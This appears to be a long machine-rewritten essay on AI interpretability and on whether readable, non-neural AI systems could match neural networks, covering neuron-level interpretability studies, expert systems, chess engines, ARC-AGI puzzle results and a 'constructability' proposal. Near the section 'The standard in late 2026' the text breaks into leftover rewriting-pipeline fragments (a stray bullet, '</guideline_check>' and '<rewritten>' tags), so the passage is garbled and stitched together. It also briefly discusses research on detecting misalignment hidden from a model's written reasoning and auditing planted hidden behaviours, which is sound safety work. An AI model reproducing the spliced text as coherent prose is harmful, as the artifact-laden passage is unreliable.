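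On small tasks, people can check whether the domain determines how hard a system is to understand. Addition modulo 113 works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. In Python, the whole program is `(a + b) % 113`. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed a small transformer that had learned this task from examples and found that it used a very different method.

The network places each number on a circle, at the angle 2π*ka*/113, where *k* is a whole number called the frequency. It combines two numbers with identities such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. It then gives each possible answer *c* the score

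cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113),

which is 1 when *c* is correct. One frequency is not enough. With *k* = 1, an answer that is off by one scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct answer. With *k* = 50, the same wrong answer scores −0.94. The network adds up the scores for several frequencies, so the correct answer stands out clearly.

A beginner can read the Python line, but decoding the network took a research project. The domain can't explain this difference, since both programs do the same task and get the same answers. Part of the difficulty is that training found a complicated method for a simple task. Even written in Python instead of stored as weights, the circular method would be harder to follow than the single line.

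Modular addition is an unusually favourable case, however, because people already knew a short, exact rule for it, whereas nobody knows one for recognising thousands of kinds of object in photographs. A readable program for that task would need a vast amount of learned detail, and five million lines of code with a million meaningless variable names might be only a little easier to understand than a network. 1a3orn's claim about the source of the difficulty does not hold in general, but it may be roughly right for untidy domains such as language and vision, where an alternative would be most valuable.

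### Simple learners and complex results

Another hope is to write a short, elegant learning algorithm and understand the algorithm itself. Byrnes objects that if the source code contained facts such as "tires are usually black", it would be horrifically complicated. If it didn't, the code would have to be a learning algorithm that finds such facts for itself. That algorithm might well be simple and legible, but so was the one that produced the language model GPT-3. The gradient descent example with one weight fits in a four-row table, but nobody can read the weights of a large language model.

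Cole Wyeth (2025) goes further in *Glass box learners want to be black box*. He thinks people could write a fairly short algorithm for intelligence, but that it would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. He cites the experience with neural networks and also makes an argument from compression. A perfectly compressed file looks random, because any visible pattern could be used to shorten it. If understanding the world means compressing what one knows about it, a system that understands a lot may also look like noise. He also cites Blum's speedup theorem, which shows that some problems have no fastest algorithm. According to a commenter, the faster programs in the proof are faster because they replace long calculations with stored answers, which would also make them harder to follow.

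Wyeth calls this intuitive speculation. His compression argument applies to a system that is as short as possible, and designers can choose to make a system longer. Clear names, comments and separate modules add length by repeating information, which helps human readers even though the computer doesn't need it. So the argument gives a reason to expect pressure towards opaque systems, especially where developers compete on efficiency, but it doesn't show that capable systems must be opaque. Wyeth still expects a deeper understanding of intelligence to lead to safer algorithms, because people could choose more wisely what the algorithms optimise.

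Wyeth's most precise support is a theorem that Shane Legg proved before he co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), considers programs that see a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next bit. The complexity of a sequence is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates it, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions. A predictor can learn a sequence if, after some point, it never guesses wrong again. The theorem is that for every *n*, any computable predictor *p* that can learn every computable sequence of complexity at most *n* satisfies

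K(*p*) > *n* − *c*,

where K(*p*) is the predictor's complexity and *c* is a constant that depends on neither *n* nor *p*.

Every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence. To prove this, we can take any predictor and generate a sequence by always doing the opposite of what it predicts. If it always guesses 0, the sequence is 1111… If it first guesses 0 and then always repeats the last bit it saw, the sequence is 1010… The predictor gets every bit wrong, so it can't learn the sequence. But the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor, because the program that generates it is only the predictor plus an instruction to flip each guess.

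The theorem covers only predictors that can learn *every* sequence up to a given complexity, which no practical system has to do. A program that always guesses 0 can learn any sequence that ends in unbroken 0s, however complex its beginning. Legg also proves that a single short program can learn every sequence whose first *n* bits some program can generate in fewer than 2ⁿ steps once *n* is large. Any sequence that a real computer could keep producing would meet that condition. The short program is far too slow to use, since after 100 bits it would run every program of up to 100 bits for 2¹⁰¹ steps each, or about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps in all. But its existence means that the theorem requires complex predictors because of sequences that are practically impossible to compute, not because of the ordinary complexity of the world.

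The theorem also concerns a program's length, which doesn't determine whether people can understand it. RenderMan's engineers can read its code even though it is long, and a very short program can behave in ways that nobody can predict. The theorem applies equally to neural and non-neural predictors, so it gives no reason to prefer either. Legg adds that above a certain complexity, probably around 1,000 bits, mathematicians can't prove that any particular predictor has this general ability, though they may still be able to prove narrower properties.

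### What researchers can now read in neural networks

Neural networks have become easier to understand, so an alternative has to meet a higher standard. Until recently, most researchers thought individual neurons were the wrong thing to study. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) explained that many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network with more concepts than neurons represents each concept with a group of neurons, and these groups overlap. Researchers therefore trained second networks, called sparse autoencoders, to represent the first network's activity as a few active features from a very large set.

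In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, found that neurons describe a language model as sparsely as autoencoder features do. Researchers could therefore trace a behaviour through a small share of the neurons without training a second network. In October, Nick Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* went much further and called superposition a misreading. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to find some of the original evidence for superposition.

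Cammarata audited the language model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. The audit found that about 90 per cent of these halves have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are still unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Many neurons that appear to mix several ideas turn out to have extended a single one. For example, one neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then during training also to "diy", and eventually to the full phrase "do it yourself", where those two letters never appear side by side. Cammarata presents all this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how weak a response can be and still count, and on what counts as one job.

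The same essay has evidence against 1a3orn's view. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the image model InceptionV1. Cammarata reports that after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons are easy to interpret. Better tools may account for some of the change, but the original design still produces messy late layers when Cammarata retrains it. So architecture can greatly affect how easy a model is to interpret, even in an untidy domain. But the improved model is still a neural network, so this doesn't show that the benefit requires a non-neural system.

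*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, tested written descriptions of neurons in a newer Qwen model. Given only a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. The researchers also switched neurons off, which made the model worse. Replacing the lost activity with activity simulated from the descriptions repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. Both tests checked predictions based on the descriptions, and few non-neural systems of comparable size have faced similar tests. But random text is an easy comparison, since a neuron that detects Colorado will seldom fire on it, and predicting one neuron's activity falls far short of predicting what the whole model will do.

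Work at Anthropic supports the main point. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes each neuron fire and what it adds to a model's output. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of sampled cases. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. In *Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on safety problems. Neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models.

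The number of neurons remains a problem even if each one has a clear function. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or piece of one) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has far more neurons. At one neuron a second, a person would need more than three days to go through the neurons needed for a single token. Byrnes's point about *M* and *N* applies here too, because a person has to deal with all of these neurons, whatever their share of the whole.

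Some of the explanations may also be false. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analysis found brain activity that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made so many comparisons that some succeeded by chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that AI researchers have the same problem. Several popular methods, including sparse autoencoders, can give plausible explanations of untrained networks, whose weights are random. An explanation that looks equally good for a trained and an untrained network can't be evidence of what training produced.

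Two leading teams have given up full understanding as their main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could make progress on directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic, towards catching misalignment that models don't mention in their written reasoning and tracing the causes of bad behaviour. Lindsey gives urgent safety needs as the reason, so the change doesn't mean that full understanding is impossible. But it does suggest that being able to interpret individual neurons has not yet enabled these teams to understand a whole model.

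### A fair comparison

None of these studies compares a neural network with an alternative that does the same job equally well. Stockfish played better after a network replaced its readable formula, so the formula may have been clear partly because it left things out. A fairer comparison would shrink the network until it played only as well as the formula, and then test which of them people could predict more accurately. If an alternative can't match a network of any useful size, this comparison isn't possible, and the alternative's readability is weak evidence that a more capable version would be readable.

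Two groups would then study each system for the same amount of time and with the same AI assistants. One group would see only examples of what the system did, and the other would also see its internal parts. Both would write down predictions for new inputs before anyone ran the system on them. Suppose the first group predicts 80 per cent of each system's answers correctly, while the second predicts 84 per cent for the network and 93 per cent for the alternative. Seeing the internals then improves predictions by 4 percentage points for the network and 13 for the alternative. Without the first group, researchers could mistake an alternative that is easier to predict from examples for one whose internals are easier to understand.

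The new inputs have to be strange enough that reading the model's internals helps to predict its behaviour. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) proposes that an explanation of a model should predict its behaviour better than reading the prompt does. It suggests testing explanations on gibberish, on patterns the model has to learn on the spot, on odd sequences known to cause strange behaviour, and on attempts to get round safeguards. An organiser could also plant a harmful behaviour that occurs once in a million inputs. A group that tried a thousand random inputs would miss it 99.9 per cent of the time, so finding it reliably would take some knowledge of the mechanism.

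An explanation of a system could also pass this sort of test even if no human could read the system. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects full explanations of neural networks to be too complicated for people, and possibly as large as the networks. *Competing with sampling* describes ARC's plan to have an algorithm use such an explanation to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a chance of one in a million. Running the model until the catastrophe happens would take around 10¹⁸ samples, but someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each chance separately, with about three million samples in total, and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. ARC's method is still at the research stage, but any architecture can be held to its standard that an explanation should give better estimates than running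 the system the same number of times.

The organisers should repeat the comparison at several sizes, because an advantage at 5 against 5,000 parameters may disappear at larger scales. They should also run it with and without names. Names that engineers wrote and checked are a real advantage, and removing them for good would be unfair to handwritten systems. But the difference between the two scores shows how much of the understanding depends on them. A few other checks can reveal explanations that rest on labels alone:

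| Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Replace the names with random strings | Predictions become much less accurate |
| Secretly swap the names of two parts | Readers explain the system just as confidently |
| Analyse an untrained network, or an alternative with shuffled parameters | The explanations look just as convincing |
| Ask what change in the world would alter a part's value | Readers can only repeat its name |
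| Switch off a part | The behaviour changes in ways its name didn't suggest |

Labels can mislead even when people derive them from data. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in a Llama model that adds the word "John" to the output for prompts about two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic method had described the neuron by the text that makes it fire. That description doesn't mention John, so someone who relied on it would have known when the neuron was active but not what it did.

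## Testing whether an alternative can match neural networks

A readable AI system protects nobody if people keep using neural networks instead. Suppose a network completes 90 of every 100 jobs a company gives it, a readable alternative completes 60, and each job is worth $100. Choosing the alternative costs the company $3,000 per hundred jobs. That choice makes financial sense only if the company expects that using the network would make it pay for more than $3,000 of extra damage over those jobs, and most of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on other people. Regulators or insurers could change this calculation, and railways already pay a great deal for signalling software they can check. But the further an alternative's performance falls below that of neural networks, the harder it is to persuade everyone to use it.

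This loss is the alternative's performance penalty. (Safety researchers use the similar term "alignment tax" for the extra cost of making a system safe.) There are two ways to measure it:

- **At equal cost:** the network's score minus the alternative's score.
- **At equal score:** the alternative's cost divided by the network's cost.

The resources counted should include the labour of building a system as well as the computing needed to run it. A system can compare well on resource use and badly on capability, because an alternative may need very little labour and computing for easy tasks but be unable to do hard ones with any amount.

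### What people built by hand

Handwritten rules could match experts in a narrow subject. In a 1979 evaluation, specialists rated 65 per cent of the treatment plans for meningitis from MYCIN, a rule-based program, as acceptable, while the plans of five Stanford faculty members scored between 42.5 and 62.5 per cent. Hospitals never adopted MYCIN. XCON, an expert system that checked and completed orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation's computers, had processed about 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy, and it saved the company an estimated $25 million a year. But its rules needed constant work. In 1987 it had about 6,200 rules, and roughly half changed every year as the products changed.

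Cyc was an attempt to do the same for common sense. Douglas Lenat, who had built Eurisko, started it in 1984 to write down what everybody knows, such as that dead people don't buy groceries. He hoped that Cyc would eventually know enough to learn the rest by reading. In 1986 he estimated that this would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. Over about four decades the project used roughly 2,000 person-years and $200 million, and its collection grew to around 30 million rules and facts. Cyc found some commercial customers, but it never learned from ordinary text as Lenat had hoped. It had 120 times as many entries as he first thought necessary, so a shortage of rules is not a convincing explanation for that failure.

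IBM's Watson beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Segerie and Gédéon, who propose building AI in plain code, count Watson as an expert system and estimate that it took about 100 person-years to build. Watson is a weaker example than they suggest, because it learned from old quiz questions how much weight to give each of its many ways of scoring an answer. It also didn't transfer easily to other tasks. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a version to recommend cancer treatments, then shelved it before doctors had used it on patients.

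In computer vision, neural networks overtook other methods suddenly. In the ImageNet contest, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, and an answer counted as wrong if the right category was not among the program's five guesses. The 2011 winner, which combined a simple trained classifier with image features designed by people, was wrong 25.8 per cent of the time. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet cut the error rate to 15.3 per cent, while the runner-up's was 26.2 per cent. By 2015 the best network's error rate was below 4 per cent. Segerie and Gédéon acknowledge that no one has solved ImageNet or the board game Go without deep learning.

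In machine translation, learning had already replaced handwritten rules before neural networks took over. Google's service used a rule-based system for most languages until 2007, when Google switched to non-neural statistical models that learned from existing translations how likely one phrase was to correspond to another. Google began switching to neural networks in 2016, and in its tests on several language pairs they made about 60 per cent fewer errors than the statistical models.

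This historical evidence is uncontrolled. Cyc's $200 million over 40 years works out to $5 million a year, far less than companies now spend on neural networks. Graphics chips also happened to suit the arithmetic of neural networks very well, a kind of luck that the computer scientist Sara Hooker calls the "hardware lottery". Symbolic AI might have gone further with comparable money and chips suited to it. But Cyc had far more labour than its founder had asked for, and AlexNet was trained on two graphics cards made for video games.

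### The bitter lesson

The best-known explanation for this record is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argues that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He describes a recurring pattern in which researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off. The breakthrough comes from people who use much more computation on search and learning, the two methods that seem to keep improving as computers get cheaper. He also argues that the contents of minds are too complex for people to write down, so developers should build in only the methods for discovering those contents.

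Search is one of the two methods Sutton recommends, although people often cite his essay as an argument for bigger neural networks. Scientific American reports that many researchers think the essay overstates its case and plays down symbolic methods, and gives Stockfish's symbolic tree of legal moves as an example. Stockfish searches that tree, so it fits Sutton's recommendation. It is a counterexample to the idea that neural networks are all anyone needs, which he does not claim.

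Segerie and Gédéon also reply that Sutton's lesson is about computation and search, not deep learning. His examples support them. Deep Blue won at chess by search, and in speech recognition, statistical models that learned from recordings beat programs based on knowledge of the human vocal tract. Neither approach needed a neural network, although neural networks later became dominant in both fields.

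This reply applies to only some of the alternatives. Program synthesis and probabilistic models can use more computation to discover more, so they are compatible with the lesson. Designs that depend on people supplying the concepts are not, although human-supplied concepts are much of what makes plain code attractive. For example, Segerie and Gédéon's own prototype recognises a flower from parts such as petals and stems that people chose in advance. The alternatives most likely to scale are therefore those that would learn most of their contents, but there is the least reason to expect these systems to stay readable.

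### The size of the penalty in chess

Chess makes it possible to put a number on the penalty, because engines play one another constantly and receive Elo ratings. If one player's rating is *d* points above another's, its expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a point, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

Equal players therefore expect 50 per cent, and a lead of 400 points gives about 91 per cent.

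According to Segerie and Gédéon, Stockfish's Elo rating rose from 2748 to 3528 between versions 1 and 10, while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. By the Elo formula, version 10 would score nearly 99 per cent against version 1. These versions had no neural network, and the later ones were far stronger than any human. Segerie and Gédéon conclude, correctly for chess, that people can keep improving a plainly coded system until it is superhuman without the code growing out of control.

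They don't discuss what happened next. The 63 per cent that Stockfish's first network scored against the handwritten formula in 2020 corresponds to a lead of about 92 points:

400 × log₁₀(0.63 / 0.37) ≈ 92.

The program had earlier gained 780 points over ten years, so this one change to the evaluation added as much as about 14 months of progress at the old rate. The first network had more than ten million weights, compared with 14,000 lines of code in the whole earlier program. The handwritten formula remained available as an option until February 2024.

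Whether 92 points matter depends on what the engine is for. The readable version is almost as useful for beating humans or finding the mistakes in a game, but the gap is too large for someone who wants to win tournaments against other engines. Outside chess, a readable system might be good enough for a hospital's staff rota, but an army or an AI company that expects to face a rival would compare it with the rival's system.

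Much of Stockfish's strength still comes from search. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a neural network with 270 million weights to choose chess moves without looking ahead. It reached grandmaster level in fast online games but remained weaker than Stockfish, whose position scores it had learned from.

### Puzzles designed to resist memorisation

A fairer test for the alternatives would reward reasoning more than stored knowledge. François Chollet, an AI researcher, designed the ARC-AGI puzzles for this purpose in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so programmers can't write the rules in advance, and there are far too few examples to train an ordinary network from scratch. The harder ARC-AGI-2 puzzles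 followed in 2025. People solve 60 per cent of these on average, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026).

Symbolic programs led at first. The best entries in the 2020 contest tried chains of handwritten grid operations until one chain reproduced all the examples, according to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026). *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) gives the 2020 winner, Icecuber, 17.0 per cent on the original puzzles and 1.6 per cent on the new ones. The fall was partly deliberate, because the designers of the new set had removed puzzles that brute-force search could solve. Neural systems did no better at the time. OpenAI's o3 fell from 53.0 to 3.0 per cent, and the designers don't treat any score below 5 per cent as meaningful.

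Neural systems then moved well ahead. The top contest score on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 was 24 per cent, at a cost of $0.20 a puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner reached 91.25 per cent in December 2026 and three other teams passed 85. A month earlier, Favole, Squillero and colleagues (2026) had written in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* that humans remained well ahead of AI on these tests.

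Brute-force search becomes impractical as programs get longer. A library of 91 operations allows 91⁵, or about six billion, chains of five operations. A computer that tests a million a second would finish them in under two hours. Chains of ten would take it 1.2 million years, even ignoring the choices within each operation, such as which colour to use. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles usually combine two or more rules, so their programs tend to be long. Training a network avoids this problem because the gradient shows which way to adjust every weight at once, and computing it takes only as much computation as a few runs of the network. Programs have no such gradient, because changing one operation usually breaks them.

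Symbolic systems need good hints about where to search, and people can write some of them by hand. Favole and colleagues' FairlySymbolic evolves both the way it divides a grid into objects and the program that moves those objects. For example, if two green squares touch only at a corner, one way of dividing the grid treats them as a single object and another treats them as two. The right division can make the program much shorter.

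Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* reports the most impressive non-neural result. Their program, AlexNot, evolves short programs that fit the examples with few errors, using handwritten pattern-matchers to guide the search. It scores 13.33 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, or 16 out of 120. It uses no neural network at run time, though Anthropic's Claude models helped with the code and research. People can read all of its reasoning, and each puzzle costs $0.000035, less than a five-thousandth of the 2025 winner's cost. AlexNot's penalty is therefore negative if 13 per cent is enough, but unlimited if 90 per cent is needed, since no known amount of extra computing would get it there.

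AlexNot also helps when combined with a neural program, and together with the one that won in 2025 it scored 31.53 per cent on the contest leaderboard. Case and Danger say they don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI.

### The price of asking for a program

*The Price of an Explanation* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent experiment on the penalty. The language model Gemini 3.5 Flash attempted the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles under two conditions: drawing the answer directly, or writing a program, mostly built from a library of 91 functions, that anyone could run on the examples. Direct answers solved 93 puzzles, and the best method that produced programs solved 68.

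The team also measured how many calls to the model each method needed to reach a similar score. Direct answering solved about 64 puzzles with 1.4 calls per puzzle. Sampling programs did slightly better but took 9.9 calls per puzzle, about seven times as many. Adding an evolutionary search that combined and altered the model's programs reduced this to 5.2. Using programs the team already had, the search also solved nine or ten more puzzles without any further calls.

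The team found a program that fitted the examples for 106 of the 120 puzzles, but at most 68 of these puzzles ended in a correct answer. Many programs followed a rule that fitted the examples but was not the intended one, like the program that always printed "A. Lovelace". Running a program on the examples therefore catches many mistakes but not this kind. However, seven puzzles were solved only by methods that wrote programs, so asking the model for a program can help as well as handicap it.

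This experiment measures how much performance is lost by requiring readable answers from a neural network, which is different from how much is lost by having no network. To estimate the second loss, the researchers ran the evolutionary search on the same 91 functions without the language model. In three attempts at all 120 puzzles, it found no program that fitted the examples. AlexNot's 16 correct answers show that a better-designed search can do more, but 16 is still far below 68.

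The table compares systems by how much of their work is neural. The scores come from different sets of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, so small differences mean little.

| System | Neural part | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Icecuber | None | 1.6% |
| Evolutionary search by Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, without a language model | None | 0% |
| AlexNot | None at run time | 13.33% |
| AlexNot with the 2025 winner | The 2025 winner | 31.53% |
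| A network with 76 million weights | Everything | 35.69% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash writing programs | Writes the programs that a search then alters | 57% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash answering directly | Everything | 77% |
| Frieder's agents | A language model writes, tests and revises the programs | 87.22% |

The network with 76 million weights that Faisal mentions deserves more attention. It was trained from scratch, so it had no internet text to draw on, and it is more than 2,000 times smaller than the language model in Frieder's system. It still scored more than twice as high as AlexNot. This makes it harder to argue that networks win only because companies spend billions on them. It also suggests that studying networks small enough to analyse thoroughly could be another hedge.

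*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes the system in the last row. Several copies of a 176-billion-weight model separately write and test programs, then another stage inspects and revises their answers. The programs are symbolic and anyone can run them, but the system needs the model to write them. The best results on this test, which once favoured symbolic search, now come from systems that use program synthesis but get nearly all of their skill at it from a neural network.

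### The standard in late 2026

text's absence of one, so none is used.
- The final contrast between EQP and the new models is substantive and stays.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
An alternative now has to match much more than puzzle-solving. Faisal's list of the year's results includes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, by Levent Alpöge working with Anthropic's Claude. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture. This long-open conjecture is that any network of points and lines that stays in one piece whichever line is cut has a set of loops covering every line exactly twice. Non-neural programs have solved open problems too. In 1996 the theorem prover EQP settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra question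 from the 1930s. But EQP searched through equations in one small formal system, while the new models choose their methods across much of mathematics and can also write software and answer questions about medicine.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test released in March 2026, show how quickly the standard set by neural networks can rise. The test consists of small video games with no instructions, so a player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score for a leading model rose from 0.51 per cent at launch to 7.78 per cent in July. By December, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 81.2 per cent in the organisers' standard setup. If a funder had started a three-year project in March to match the best networks' score at the time, that target would have been out of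 date within months.

A network's score also depends heavily on the software around it. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup and 100 per cent when the software let it keep its earlier reasoning between moves. Zeng and colleagues had existing models write each game's rules as a program, check it against everything seen so far, and use it to plan their moves. The models then scored about 99 per cent on the public games, with no change to their weights.

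Some networks build such models without being told to. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the system wrote down game mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of play. It needed fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96 per cent of levels. Explicit rules and planning are evidently useful, as supporters of symbolic AI have always maintained, but a neural network can learn to produce the rules itself.

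### Whether intelligence needs a network

Nobody has built a non-neural system with anything like the range of neural networks, but that doesn't prove that nobody can. Segerie and Gédéon ask whether anything other than connectionism, the older name for building intelligence from many simple connected units, can become as general and human-like. They call this question "non-connectionism scalability" and regard it as a central crux for their plan.

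One argument that neural networks are necessary is based on what perception requires. Images and sounds reach a computer as long lists of numbers, and recognising a face or a word in them means weighing thousands of weak clues to estimate a probability. Any system that does this well will therefore need a huge number of adjustable parameters and a lot of arithmetic. This is plausible for perception, where hand-built systems did worst, but a large probabilistic model fits that description just as well as a neural network. The argument also applies less to planning or proof, where search has done well.

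Another argument for neural networks is that brains are networks. Brains show that a network can be sufficient for general intelligence, but not that one is necessary, just as birds didn't show that flight requires flapping wings. There is also a mathematical argument. In 1989 George Cybenko proved that a large enough network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function over a limited range to any desired accuracy. But a large enough lookup table can do the same, so this doesn't set networks apart. The theorem also doesn't show that training will find the right weights or that the network will be a practical size.

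A commenter on the forum post *For the Record* (2023) claims that every intelligent system is a special case of deep learning, because all of them adjust large networks of interactions. A Bayesian network with a million learned probabilities would count as deep learning by that definition. This makes the claim hard to refute, but also useless to a funder deciding which systems to build.

The better argument for neural networks is practical. They are the only known systems that keep learning from more data on almost any subject as people add computation, and gradient descent makes this feasible. An alternative would need its own way to improve millions of parts at once, or a source of hints as good as a language model's. No theorem rules that out, but the attempts so far have either fallen well short or used a neural network to supply the hints.

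Others doubt that neural networks are sufficient. *The AI Race* (Sublime, 2024) argues that deep networks are too limited to become a general intelligence that surpasses the most gifted people, so the danger lies in how people use and regulate existing models. *For the Record* predicted in early 2023 that deep learning will not be enough to create superintelligence. It also made the stronger prediction that the first superintelligence won't contain any deep learning, not even a few layers for processing images. One commenter gave the stronger prediction a less than 15 per cent chance of being right.

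Progress since then has gone against the sceptics but hasn't settled the matter. *For the Record* sets its threshold at feats such as building a Dyson sphere, a structure that would capture most of a star's energy, so no result from 2026 could refute it. Waiting for that kind of evidence would be unwise. Another commenter asked whether a system based on deep learning could cause a catastrophe before anyone builds a superintelligence, and neither prediction rules this out. A third asked whether AI built by machine learning could design its own successor. If it could, neural networks might find the new paradigm soon after reaching their own limits.

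If neural networks are necessary for general intelligence, no amount of funding will produce a non-neural replacement, although narrow non-neural systems could still be worth having. If networks are merely insufficient, there is more time to develop alternatives, and a long plateau would make AI companies look for them too. The ARC Prize Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas instead of new uses of old ones. Networks stayed near zero on ARC-AGI-3 for about four months. If they stayed near zero on ARC-AGI-4 for several years while a symbolic system improved, the case for a new paradigm would be much stronger.

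Most of the failures in this history involved people writing rules at human speed. Writing rules is now cheap, but only because neural networks can do it.

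## Using neural networks to write readable replacements

If neural networks can write rules cheaply, they could write the program that replaces them. People would use a network only to write the program, then check the code and run it without the network, so nobody would need to understand the network's weights. The plan works only if a network can express what it has learned as code, and if reviewers can catch anything harmful in that code.

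### Building an AI by pull request

Segerie and Gédéon proposed a concrete version in 2024 and called it "constructability". It copies the way programmers change shared software, which is through pull requests. One person proposes an edit, others review it, and it joins the main program only if they approve. In constructability this cycle takes the place of gradient descent. A robot that washes dishes might develop like this:

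1. A language model writes a simple control program in ordinary code.
2. The program runs in a simulated kitchen, where the robot raises its left arm too far and breaks a plate.
3. The model proposes an edit, such as a limit on how far the arm can rise while it holds something.
4. Automatic tests check the edited part on its own, and language models and people review the code.
5. If the edit passes, it joins the program, and the version history records what changed and why.
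6. Once the whole program has passed an audit, people install it in real robots. It learns nothing further there, and the model that wrote it stays confined to the laboratory.

Each change to a readable replacement comes with an explanation, and engineers who find bad behaviour later can search the history for the edit that introduced it. In a neural network, a single step of gradient descent can change every weight at once without an explanation.

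Segerie and Gédéon would build many narrow programs in this way instead of one general one, allowing small neural networks where plain code is too hard to write. They also expect the simulated kitchen to be a large network, because they think a complete simulation is too hard to write in code. That network's mistakes about physics could distort the results of every test that relies on it.

Two systems from 2023 encouraged Segerie and Gédéon. In Voyager, GPT-4 played Minecraft by writing small functions and reusing them for harder tasks. Voyager wrote its functions as it played, whereas they would check the whole library first and delete skills such as "Combat humans". Eureka (unrelated to the proof service) wrote reward functions for training simulated robots, and on most tasks these worked better than experts' own. Eureka is weaker evidence than Voyager because the robots' behaviour still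 came from neural networks that learned from those rewards.

### A flower recogniser made of parts

Handwritten systems did worst at perception, so Segerie and Gédéon chose a perception task for their prototype. It recognises one ImageNet category, mostly daisies. The prototype is a set of tiny networks rather than plain code, and people chose each network's job. It treats a flower as a head, a leaf and a stem, and the head as petals and a central disk. An existing neural network cut the photographs into pieces, and each tiny network learned to recognise one kind of piece against a black background. The researchers wanted a language model to sort the pieces for training, but it made too many mistakes, so they sorted them by hand.

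| Component | Adjustable numbers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Flower head (combines the petal and disk networks) | 25 | 85% |
| Leaf | 960 | about 90% |
| Stem | 960 | about 90% |
| Whole flower (combines the parts) | 25 | 76% |
| Ordinary network doing the whole task | about 1,000 | 92% |

Half of the test photographs showed the flower, so guessing would have produced about 50 errors per 100 photographs. The prototype made 24 and the ordinary network made 8. That is a large difference for an easy task, which involved only one category with easily named parts.

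Segerie and Gédéon also replaced the petal network with one that had started from different random weights and been trained on slightly different data. Accuracy did not noticeably fall, even though they retrained nothing else. A neuron moved between two ordinary networks could not be expected to work as well, because neurons take on different functions in each training run. The prototype therefore has some of the separability that Hendrycks says developers gave up along with symbolic AI. Its users can also check each part separately. On one photograph, the petal detector was right and the disk detector was wrong, so the researchers knew what to fix next.

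But a petal is easy to define, and most of what a large network has learned may not divide into such clearly defined parts. The petal network's internals are also no easier to read than those of any other network its size.

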